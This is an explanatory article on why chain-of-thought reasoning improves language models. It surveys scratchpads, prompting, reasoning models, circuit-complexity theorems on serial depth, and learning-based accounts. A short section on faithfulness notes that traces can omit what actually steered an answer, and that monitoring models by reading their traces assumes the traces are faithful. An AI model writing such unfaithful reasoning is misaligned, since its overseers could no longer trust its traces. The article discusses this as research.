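# Why chain-of-thought reasoning helps language models

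## What chain of thought is and what has to be explained

Chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It may include calculations, recalled facts, tentative conclusions or corrections. A trace is one chain of thought, written by one model for one question. A direct answer is an answer with no such text before it. Language models get many questions right with a trace that they get wrong when they answer directly, and since 2024 developers have trained models to write long traces. Researchers agree that chain of thought helps, but their explanations differ on which tasks should benefit, what should happen when a trace is edited, and how far a trace can be trusted as a record of what the model did.

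### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers in order. For example, the larger of the two versions of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model with public weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 61 layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

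Each layer starts with attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, writes the output of attention at one position as a weighted average of the vectors x at the positions it can draw on:

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

The network computes the weights a from the text. They are large for positions relevant to the current one and close to zero for the others. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

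After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network on the longer text. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

The depth of a pass does not depend on the question. "What is 2 + 2?" and an olympiad problem go through the same 61 layers before the model produces the next token. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought this was at least part of why the language models of the time failed at long sums and at predicting the output of computer programs. Developers have not compensated by building much deeper networks. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measure roughly how long a sequence of operations a model can run without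 passing through readable text. They find that in models with public weights, this length mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

A written token also carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, which nothing inside the network can do. Suppose the model has worked out a partial result at layer 50 of its 61 layers. Later positions can pick up the result through attention, but only in the eleven layers above 50, because each layer reads what the layer below it produced. If the model writes the result down, the token enters the next pass at layer 1, and all 61 layers can use it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, William Merrill, whose theorems make the resulting limits precise, described transformers as "quite weak" at immediate answers.

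### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye's group, at MIT and Google, kept the architecture the same but trained models to write the steps of a calculation in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model first wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without the scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with it did better the larger they were. On evaluating small polynomials, the scratchpad raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model with four examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%. Nye and colleagues offered several reasons, most of which are still under discussion: the model can compute for as long as the task requires, it can store results in the text and refer back to them, and turning each result into a definite token may stop small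 errors from accumulating. They added that people can read the scratchpad and find the mistakes.

The next step was to drop the special training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model imitated the format on a new question. This is called few-shot prompting, where the "shots" are the examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models they tried. The method did not help models below about 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical traces and did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold applied to the models of 2022. *Exstill* (2026) cites a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 4B, that scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with its thinking mode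 on and 41.7 with it off.

Chain of thought does not require worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" before the answer, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final result. The same model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

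Developers next built reasoning models using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, whereas ordinary training has it imitate text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy kept rising as o1 spent longer on its traces, which OpenAI did not show to users in raw form. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but not for the content of the reasoning. During training, its traces grew steadily longer and came to include checks and second attempts, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By November 2026, according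 to *Exstill*, every frontier model reasons in this way, and customers choose how much effort to pay for.

### The puzzle

Differences between networks explain part of this history, since o1 and GPT-4o are different models and training changed R1-Zero's weights. But the gain also appears when the weights stay the same. Kojima's group changed only one sentence of the prompt. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a recent open model, describes thinking as a flag that the user sets with each request, with the same weights used for both settings. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes the Qwen3 models in the same way. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that one of them, Qwen3-4B, scored 61.7% on the 2024 AIME with thinking on and 20.7% with it off. The gap would probably be larger if the model had answered directly, because even with thinking off it wrote about 4,600 tokens per problem.

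The gap is smaller when a model already does well without chain of thought. On 77 questions from an official LSAT, the American law-school admission test, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 98.7% correctly with thinking and 93.5% without. The difference is four questions, too few to rule out chance.

Any such gap is odd because the model produces a trace using only the question and its own weights, plus some random choice among likely tokens. The question already determines the answer; a word problem, for example, has one right solution. The trace therefore cannot contain evidence about the answer that the question and the weights lacked, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by writing one first. A web search, by contrast, can bring in a fact the model never had.

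A model that answers a question q directly gives answer a with probability p(a | q). A model that writes a trace z first picks the trace with probability p(z | q) and then gives answer a with probability p(a | q, z). Its overall probability of answering a is therefore the average of p(a | q, z) over all the traces it might write, weighted by p(z | q). For a perfectly consistent reasoner, this average equals p(a | q). For real language models the two differ, sometimes by tens of percentage points, and a theory of chain of thought has to explain that difference.

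### One word problem, step by step

Take a problem with three steps of arithmetic and one sentence that has no bearing on them:

> A baker fills 5 trays with a dozen rolls each. Her oven is 15 years old. She burns 4 of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of 8. How many bags does she fill?

To answer directly, the model has to get from this text to "7" in the pass that produces the answer. A large model today can probably do that, and the example is small only so that readers can follow it. With a trace, the text continues as follows.

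| Newly written | Still to compute | Added to the text | No longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (the question alone) | (5 × a dozen − 4) ÷ 8 | nothing yet | the oven's age |
| "A dozen is 12, so there are 5 × 12 = 60 rolls." | (60 − 4) ÷ 8 | 12 and 60 | the trays, the dozen |
| "60 − 4 = 56 are left." | 56 ÷ 8 | 56 | 60, the burnt rolls |
| "56 ÷ 8 = 7 bags." | nothing | 7 | everything except 7 |

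In the "still to compute" column, each line leaves a smaller problem than the one before, so no single pass has to do all of the arithmetic. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, a 2026 conference paper, treats answering as a choice among many options and shows that the error grows as a power of the number of options. Under that model, three choices among ten options each can produce less error than one choice among a thousand.

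Information augmentation is the growth of the text itself. The question doesn't state that a dozen is 12. The model has this fact in its weights, and writing it out puts it where attention can reach it. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) summarises similar earlier work, according to which CoT helps partly by retrieving relevant information and placing it in the context. The number 60 follows from the question, so writing it down adds nothing for a reader who could instantly work out everything the question implies. It still helps a transformer, because a later pass can attend to that one token instead of redoing the multiplication.

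Chain of thought also helps a model filter out irrelevant information. A model that answers directly has to keep the oven's age, which appears among the other numbers, out of the calculation while doing everything else. The trace never mentions the age, and by the last line only 56 and 8 matter. *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal account of filtering. It studied transformers that learn a composite function, one function applied to the output of another, from examples in the prompt. In its analysis, attention picks out the data for the current step, and the model then has only that step to learn.

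Even with filtering, the model must keep consulting the question. The 8 appears only in the question until the last line of the trace, so a model that attended only to its own recent text would miss it. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and failed traces on the same prompts and finds a similar pattern. In the lower layers, steps in the correct traces continue to depend visibly on the question, while steps in the failed ones depend mostly on themselves and their immediate neighbours. The comparison doesn't show whether this narrow focus causes the failure or appears because the reasoning has already gone wrong.

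The three benefits occur together in the baker's problem. The line "60 − 4 = 56 are left" shortens the remaining work, adds a number that makes two others unnecessary, and adds a forward pass with each of its tokens. Separating these effects requires dedicated experiments, such as removing the content from traces or adding more distractions to problems. Two other accounts compete with all three explanations. According to the learning account, training text connects neighbouring facts far more often than distant ones, so a model learns short steps well and long jumps badly. According to the sceptical account, the meaning of the steps matters little, and extra tokens or a familiar format would produce much of the same gain.

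### Helping, reliance and faithfulness

Discussions of CoT often confuse three questions: why written steps help, whether a given answer relies on them, and whether they are faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the answer.

A model relies on its written steps to the extent that changing them changes its answer. Suppose an experimenter alters the baker's trace to read "60 − 4 = 48 are left" and lets the model continue. If it answers 6, it used the altered number. If it still answers 7, it got the result from somewhere else, perhaps from its passes over the question before it wrote anything. The original trace might still accurately describe how the model reached 7, even if the model relied little on it.

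The trace can also leave out what decided the answer, even when the answer depends entirely on the written steps. For example, if the user says in the prompt that the answer is surely 7, that remark may steer the model towards arithmetic that gives 7. Every step may be correct, yet the remark may not appear in the trace.

When Wei and colleagues tried prompts that put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The gain therefore depends, at least on average, on the steps coming first, though this result reveals little about any single answer. They also read 50 traces that had led one of their models, LaMDA 137B, to a correct answer, and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. This is evidence that the traces were correct, but Wei and colleagues were careful about whether they were faithful. They wrote that a trace suggests how the model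 might have reached its answer, and that fully describing the underlying computation remained an open question. OpenAI expressed a similar reservation when it proposed to monitor o1 by reading its traces, "Assuming it is faithful and legible". *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues of research on how models reason, discusses the reasons why CoT helps and its value as an explanation under separate headings. It reports good support for several of the reasons, and substantial evidence that traces often fail to reflect how the model reached its decision.

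## The view that written steps supply serial computation

A forward pass always runs through the same number of layers, but many problems need more consecutive operations as they get longer. Serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. According to the depth account of chain of thought, a direct answer fails when a problem requires more serial depth than the layers supply, and writing out steps helps because each written token allows another pass through all the layers.

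Serial depth is different from the amount of work. Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but a group of people could finish in ten rounds by adding 500 pairs at the same time, then pairing up the 500 subtotals, and so on. Transformers suit this kind of work because they do most of the arithmetic in a pass in parallel. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved some of the first theorems on the subject in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They attribute the failure of direct answers to a problem's "parallel complexity", and explicitly not to the amount of computation it requires.

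### Circuits and four classes of problem

Theorists make the idea precise with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Its inputs are bits, each gate computes a simple function (AND, OR or NOT) of the bits that reach it, and the last gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how long the circuit would take if every gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready.

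Each circuit handles only one input length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The important measure is how fast their size and depth grow with n. Size is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | What defines it | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Polynomial size and fixed depth; AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Does a text contain a given word? |
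| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s in the input odd? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, depth proportional to log n; gates take at most two inputs | What is the value of a nested formula of ANDs and ORs? |
| P | Ordinary programs that run in polynomial time | What does a circuit output, given its description and inputs? |

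Each class contains the ones above it, apart from a technicality about how the circuits for different input lengths relate to one another. TC0 is larger than AC0 because majority gates make it possible to count the 1s in an input, while AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether that count is odd or even. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a tree of two-input gates, about log n deep, can replace a majority gate with n inputs. Most theorists believe NC1 is larger than TC0, and much of what follows depends on that belief.

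### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

Any transformer can be turned into a circuit by replacing its arithmetic with gates that work on bits. Within a layer, the network multiplies numbers, takes exponentials, divides, and adds up as many terms as there are positions in the text. Majority circuits of fixed depth can do each of these, including the long sum. Each layer therefore adds a fixed depth, and 61 layers add 61 times as much. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass, modeled this way, can solve only problems in TC0.

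Their proof assumes logarithmic precision, meaning that the bits in each of the network's numbers grow in proportion to log n, which is enough to store a position in the text or to count up to n. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed that case, with rounding after every addition, and found that the limit drops to AC0.

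In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a running count gets stuck there. Repeated rounded addition also can't track whether a count is odd or even, although that needs no large numbers. Adding the same term to two totals never reverses their order, so a total that repeatedly receives the same term can't keep alternating between two values. Li and colleagues based their proof that fixed-precision sums can be computed in AC0 on this observation.

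Writing a token gets around both limits because a result computed in the late layers of one pass becomes an input to the first layer of the next. The circuit for the whole run, including the trace, therefore gets deeper as the trace gets longer. The pass that begins the answer still has the same fixed depth as any other, so any serial work that doesn't fit in that pass must already be written in the trace.

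### Tracking five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row while someone shuffles them. Which cup is first at the end?

| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards | Shuffles left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 5 |
| Swap the first and third cups | C B A D E | 4 |
| Move the last cup to the front | E C B A D | 3 |
| Swap the second and fifth cups | E D B A C | 2 |
| Reverse the row | C A B D E | 1 |
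| Swap the first and fourth cups | D A B C E | 0 |

A model that writes out the middle column needs only the latest arrangement and the next shuffle to produce each line. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so each line amounts to a lookup in a fixed table, which is no harder for the three-thousandth shuffle than for the third. Once the model has written E D B A C, it can ignore the first three shuffles because that arrangement records their combined effect.

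A model that answers directly has to combine all the shuffles in one pass, but it doesn't have to take them in order. Two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a network can merge neighbours in pairs and then merge the results in pairs again, as with the thousand numbers. Eight shuffles take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and n take about log₂ n. Each round has a fixed depth, which puts the problem in NC1. But the number of rounds grows with n, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't use this method once n is large enough.

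If any method could track the five cups at fixed depth, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is NC1-complete, which means that a simple AC0 circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a series of shuffles of five objects. A fixed-depth method for tracking the cups could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC1 at fixed depth.

Barrington's translation represents a bit by a shuffle of the cups, which is performed if the bit is 1 and skipped if it is 0. To compute the AND of two bits with shuffles s and t, it performs s, then t, then undoes s, then undoes t. If the first bit is 0, both s and its reversal are skipped, so t is followed by its own reversal and every cup ends where it started. The same happens if the second bit is 0. If both bits are 1, the cups end up rearranged, provided that s followed by t gives a different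 result from t followed by s. A NOT needs just one extra shuffle.

Since s and t can themselves be series built in this way, the construction handles nested formulas. Each level makes the series about four times longer, so c·log₂ n levels give a length of n to the power 2c, which is polynomial. The construction needs at least five cups. With four or fewer, enough nesting leaves every cup where it started, and TC0 circuits can track the cups.

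### What the theorems prove

Feng and colleagues applied this reasoning to two tasks from school mathematics. One is to evaluate an expression with brackets and the four operations, and the other is to solve m linear equations in m unknowns. They work with remainders modulo a prime so that each number fits in a single token. Assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1 and that precision is logarithmic, they prove that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the length of the vectors, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can answer every case directly.

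A transformer of constant size can do both tasks at any length if it writes a trace. Feng and colleagues construct one with five layers for arithmetic and one with four for equations. The arithmetic model repeatedly rewrites the expression in ordinary notation, carrying out one operation each time and copying the rest. Feng and colleagues extend the result to dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones, computing each answer from entries already in the table.

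Li and colleagues give the most general construction, in which a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, computing one gate per token. The vector that marks each position in the text also holds the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the model writes the result. For the circuit "x₂ AND NOT x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes "1 1", where the first 1 is the value of NOT x₁ and the second is the AND of that value with x₂. Polynomial-size circuits can compute anything a polynomial-time program can, so a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve every problem in P. However, the construction allows different weights for each input length, while a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

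In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal studied a single model that handles inputs of all lengths, and asked how much a given number of written steps adds to what it can compute. Their positive results depend on a slightly more general form of the normalisation that transformers apply between layers.

A transformer gains little from about log n steps, which is about ten steps for an input of a thousand tokens (using log₂). Li and colleagues show that in their setting it stays within TC0, or within AC0 at constant precision. A trace this short has only polynomially many possible versions, so a shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

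About n steps are enough for every regular language, meaning any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. The cups problem is an example, with 120 states. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, about n steps are enough to solve some problems that no single pass can. With polynomially many steps, a model can solve exactly the problems in P.

These results are mostly about how many steps suffice. Merrill and Sabharwal give a simple argument, with no unproved assumptions, for how many steps a problem requires. The number of operations in each pass is roughly proportional to the length of the text so far, so t steps on an input of length n take about (n + t)² operations in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. A problem that takes n⁴ operations therefore needs about n² steps.

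In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues obtained sharper bounds for particular problems. Attention in their model reads only the highest-scoring position, whereas real attention averages over many. To decide whether an input contains an odd number of 1s, such a transformer needs a trace that grows in proportion to the input's length. A transformer with averaging attention and logarithmic precision could in principle do this in one pass, so the bound depends on the weaker attention as well as the problem.

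### From some inputs to most inputs

An impossibility theorem of this kind proves only that the model gets some input wrong. A model could fail on one series of shuffles in a billion, which nobody would notice, and still be consistent with the theorem. To address this, He and colleagues ask how accurate a shallow circuit can be on average, and they call the best achievable accuracy the ceiling of the task.

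For the even shuffles of five objects (the 60 that amount to an even number of swaps), a shallow circuit can do no better than guessing, 1 in 60, on random series that are long enough, still assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1. Random series are hard because any particular series can be converted into a random-looking one with the same overall effect. The conversion inserts a random shuffle after each move, undoes it just before the next, and merges neighbouring shuffles. A shallow circuit that did well on random series could therefore do well on the hard ones too, once they were converted.

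He and colleagues prove that if a finished trace is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens, no transformer can exceed the ceiling, regardless of training. The proof is short, because a shallow circuit can produce the replacement, and adding one pass of the transformer still gives a shallow circuit. By similar reasoning, no shallow computation can produce even an approximate version of a trace that lifts a model above the ceiling. For example, a model can't write out all the cup arrangements at once, because the last one is the answer.

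### What happens in trained models

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Feng and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on a million examples of each task. When the training data included worked steps, three-layer models reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on systems of five equations, where the steps run to roughly 500 tokens. Models of three to five layers trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

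A three-layer model trained on traces for expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. But the arithmetic problems in the main comparison had at most six operators. It is hard to know whether five layers were too few to solve those problems or training never produced a method that five layers could carry out.

Li and colleagues addressed part of this worry by training a third group of models with "hints" as a control, since worked steps give a model more to learn from as well as more passes. The models trained with hints learned to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions but could not write them down and read them back.

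Only the models with traces succeeded on series of five-element permutations (the cup problem). The others mostly stayed near 20%, the score for guessing one number out of five. Models with traces also did clearly better on circuit value, the problem in the last row of the table of classes, and on iterated squaring, in which the model repeatedly squares a number, keeping the remainder modulo a prime. The advantage was largest for models with few layers, as the depth account predicts. The theoretical support is weaker for iterated squaring, because the task as Li and colleagues built it does not quite meet the conditions under which cryptographers believe it is serial.

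The fourth task was addition modulo 7. TC0 circuits can do it, so a single forward pass should be enough, and shallow models trained with hints handled it at moderate lengths. Models that wrote out their steps still did much better on long inputs, so something other than the limits of TC0 must account for that advantage.

He and colleagues come closest to showing that depth itself is the limit. They trained four-layer transformers on series of 8 to 128 group elements, using groups that included the even permutations of five objects. Models with traces solved series of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the trace. Models without traces matched them only up to a certain length, which grew with the number of layers.

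Among models that learned to write a fixed number of steps, only those that wrote one step per element succeeded. In theory, half as many steps should be enough, because a single pass could combine two or three shuffles before writing anything. The models evidently did not learn to do this.

### The unproved assumption

As of early December 2026, nobody has announced a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1, although AI systems settled many old questions in the field that autumn. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open in August and describes one route to a proof. A majority circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c ≈ 2.41, to tell whether n input bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1, would separate the two classes.

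The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) covers 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, but not this separation. A proof that VP ≠ VNP followed in November. It is a landmark separation for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, whereas Boolean circuits operate on bits. Lance Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

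Experts disagree about how soon such techniques will arrive. On the more famous question of P and NP, Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson feels that a proof is not far off, as he writes in his blog post on the November 2026 results, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

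The assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1 could also be false. Wide agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it used to be. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how quickly computers can multiply large tables of numbers, was 2, but it is 9/4. However, that result showed that a problem was harder than people had believed, whereas TC0 = NC1 would mean that a whole class of problems is easier.

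The depth account doesn't rest entirely on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. At constant precision it needs no conjecture, because AC0 circuits provably can't determine whether the number of 1s in an input is odd or even, while a trace with one step per bit can. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the cups example would no longer support the account, but circuit value still might. Circuit value is among the hardest problems in P, so a single pass can't solve it unless TC0 contains everything in P, which would be much more surprising. Even for the cups, equality would only mean that some fixed depth is enough, and that depth could be in the thousands.

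### Lengths that no prompt reaches

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu removed the conjecture in another way in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). Their task is to apply a series of functions, all described in the prompt, each to the output of the one before. With a trace, the model can look up one value at a time and write it down. For a direct answer from a model with L layers, they prove that

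H × d × p ≥ n^(1/2^(4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation in each layer), d the length of the vectors, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. A model that falls short of this must fail.

A model with 7 billion parameters might have 28 layers and a product H × d × p of around a million, which makes the exponent 1/2¹¹². The inequality then fails only when n exceeds a million to the power 2¹¹², or roughly 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. A very long prompt has about 10⁶ tokens. For any text that could exist, the theorem does not rule out a direct answer.

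The conditional theorems have a milder form of the same problem. If one layer could carry out one round of merging, 61 layers could handle 2⁶¹ shuffles, more than two billion billion. Even if each round took six layers, the same model could complete ten rounds and handle about a thousand shuffles. The cup argument therefore doesn't prove that a large current model must fail on a series of realistic length, and it is even less relevant to the baker's three steps of arithmetic.

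Defenders reply that Chen, Peng and Wu wanted to show that the separation exists without relying on a conjecture, and that their formula does not estimate where real models break down. The true threshold may be far lower, but lower bounds are very hard to prove. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that lower bounds for encoders, in which each position can also draw on later ones, would imply breakthrough circuit bounds.

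The better reply comes from the behaviour of trained networks. He and colleagues' models without traces failed at lengths between 8 and 128, and adding layers changed the length at which they failed, as one would expect if each layer does a limited amount of serial work. Those models had few layers and a single task. Large language models have many more layers but must also use them to read the question and recall facts, so how much serial work they can do in one pass has to be measured.

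### Expressible and learned

Most of the positive theorems are proved by constructing a network that can do the task. Feng and colleagues chose weights that solve arithmetic step by step, and Li and colleagues stored an entire circuit in the position vectors. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may never find anything similar. Feng and colleagues say that they study what a transformer can express and leave generalisation, meaning success on problems unlike those in training, to later work.

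Even when a problem lies within TC0, so that weights for answering it directly exist, training can fail to find them. Addition modulo 7 seems to be an example. If such cases are common, much of the benefit of written steps comes on problems that a single pass has enough depth to solve.

The defenders have a good answer on impossibility. If no weights allow a direct answer, no training method will find such weights, which is why He and colleagues' theorems hold for every transformer. The defenders can also cite the hint experiment, in which models saw the same intermediate results during training but failed when they couldn't write them down.

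But that experiment matches only the number of intermediate results, not how hard each one is to learn. A model with hints has to compute the arrangement after 50 shuffles from the shuffles alone, while a model with a trace starts from the arrangement after 49 and applies one more. The model with hints may fail because it has too few layers, or because it never learns during training to merge shuffles in pairs. Its 20% accuracy is consistent with either explanation.

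## The view that short steps are easier to learn

According to the learning account of chain of thought, writing lets a model reach a distant answer through short steps it has learned well. Models seem to learn long jumps badly, partly because of their training text and partly because of how gradient descent works.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start with a property of the text that they call local structure, which means that things that strongly influence each other tend to appear together and distantly related things don't. For example, Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries seldom describe the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate in France's capital can use two connections it has often seen if it first writes that the capital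 is Paris.

For an example with numbers, suppose that heavy snow (A) often stops the school buses (B), and that classrooms are often half empty (C) when the buses stop. Weather reports mention snow and buses, school records mention buses and attendance, and no text mentions snow and attendance together. A model can learn from this text that

P(B | A) = 0.9, P(C | B) = 0.8, P(C | not B) = 0.1

If snow affects attendance only through the buses, then

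P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

To answer directly, the model needs P(C | A), which it never had a chance to learn. It may instead use the overall rate of half-empty classrooms. If the buses stop on 20% of days, that rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, which is 49 percentage points below P(C | A).

When the model writes a trace, it first states whether the buses are running. Nine times out of ten it states that they aren't and then gives C a probability of 0.8; otherwise it gives 0.1. The average over traces is 0.73. Locality therefore explains how a model's direct answer can be so far from the average over its traces. A single trace gives either 0.8 or 0.1, so the benefit depends on averaging. In the experiments, one or two sampled traces did worse than a direct guess, and more than three did better.

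Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of any length. Each variable in the chain depends only on the one before it, and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. The model minimises its prediction error plus a term that pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities for all values. For neighbours, the best model mixes the true probabilities with equal ones. For distant pairs the data contain nothing, so only the pull remains and the model predicts equal probabilities. Chaining the learned links gives a mixture with some weight λ on the truth, and therefore

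error of the chained estimate = (1 − λ) × error of the direct guess

If each link has a weight of 0.9 on the truth, two links give λ = 0.81 and leave 19% of the error. Ten links leave 65%, so long chains still help, but less. (The proof also requires a symmetry in the probabilities that the snow example lacks. Prystawski and colleagues say they could relax it if the model fell back on how common each value is.)

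The half of the theorem about direct guesses is close to an assumption. The theorem allows the model to be any probability distribution, so nothing the model learns about one pair carries over to another. Real networks do generalise, but only an experiment can show whether they generalise to distant pairs.

For that experiment, Prystawski and colleagues generated ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random links, and trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on each. Every training sample listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood. The test used strongly related pairs that never appeared together in training. The model estimated these relationships much better when it first generated the variables in between, a difference they call the reasoning gap. It did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the experimenters chose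 them, but generating irrelevant variables did not help.

The gap between direct guesses and chained estimates almost vanished when samples contained nearly all the variables, so the network's depth can't explain it. Intermediate steps also helped little when the neighbourhoods came from a different world's links, because the model then had no reliable links to chain. Direct guesses there stayed close to each value's base rate. With the correct neighbourhoods, direct guesses were almost as far from the base rates as chained estimates were, so the models had probably learned something about distant pairs of variables without writing out the steps between them.

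A model trained on local neighbourhoods also needed less training data when it reasoned in steps. It needed about 200 million tokens to reach an accuracy that a model predicting answers directly reached after about 650 million, even though the second model had seen the test pairs together.

### Finding the hidden bits

Locality concerns pairs that are missing from the data. Training also fails on parity, even though every example contains the full question and the right answer. The input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s among k of them is odd or even. The learner isn't told which k positions count. For example, if positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 count and the string is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, those positions hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is odd.

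Once the positions are known, a single forward pass can in principle compute the answer, but finding the positions is hard. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the average error, so it needs partly correct solutions to have lower error than wrong ones, and with parity they don't. A network that has found positions 2, 3 and 5 but uses 7 instead of 8 is right on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than guessing.

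Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on a bound that makes this precise. If the network's gradients have size at most F, the part of the training gradient that depends on the hidden positions has variance at most F² divided by the number of possible sets of positions. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 positions out of 64, so the useful signal is typically less than a billionth of F, and ordinary noise hides it.

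Intermediate steps restore the partial credit. In the example, the trace gives the parity of bits 2 and 3 (even), then of bits 5 and 8 (odd), then of those two results (odd). Each step depends on two earlier entries, and 64 bits form only 2,016 pairs. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer learns any such parity in a single gradient update if it has somewhat more than d² examples and sees the correct earlier steps during training. The update shifts attention towards the two positions that each step depends on. If the model must build on its own earlier steps, log₂ k updates are enough, provided a filter blocks later steps until the earlier ones are informative.

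The experiment on 32 hidden bits out of 64 separates learning from depth unusually well. The model trained on answers alone also ran 31 times on its own output, so it had as many consecutive passes as a full trace allows, but it learned nothing. A model with the same architecture solved the problem when training also scored the intermediate results and supplied the correct earlier ones. When the model had to use its own earlier results without the filter, errors accumulated and it failed.

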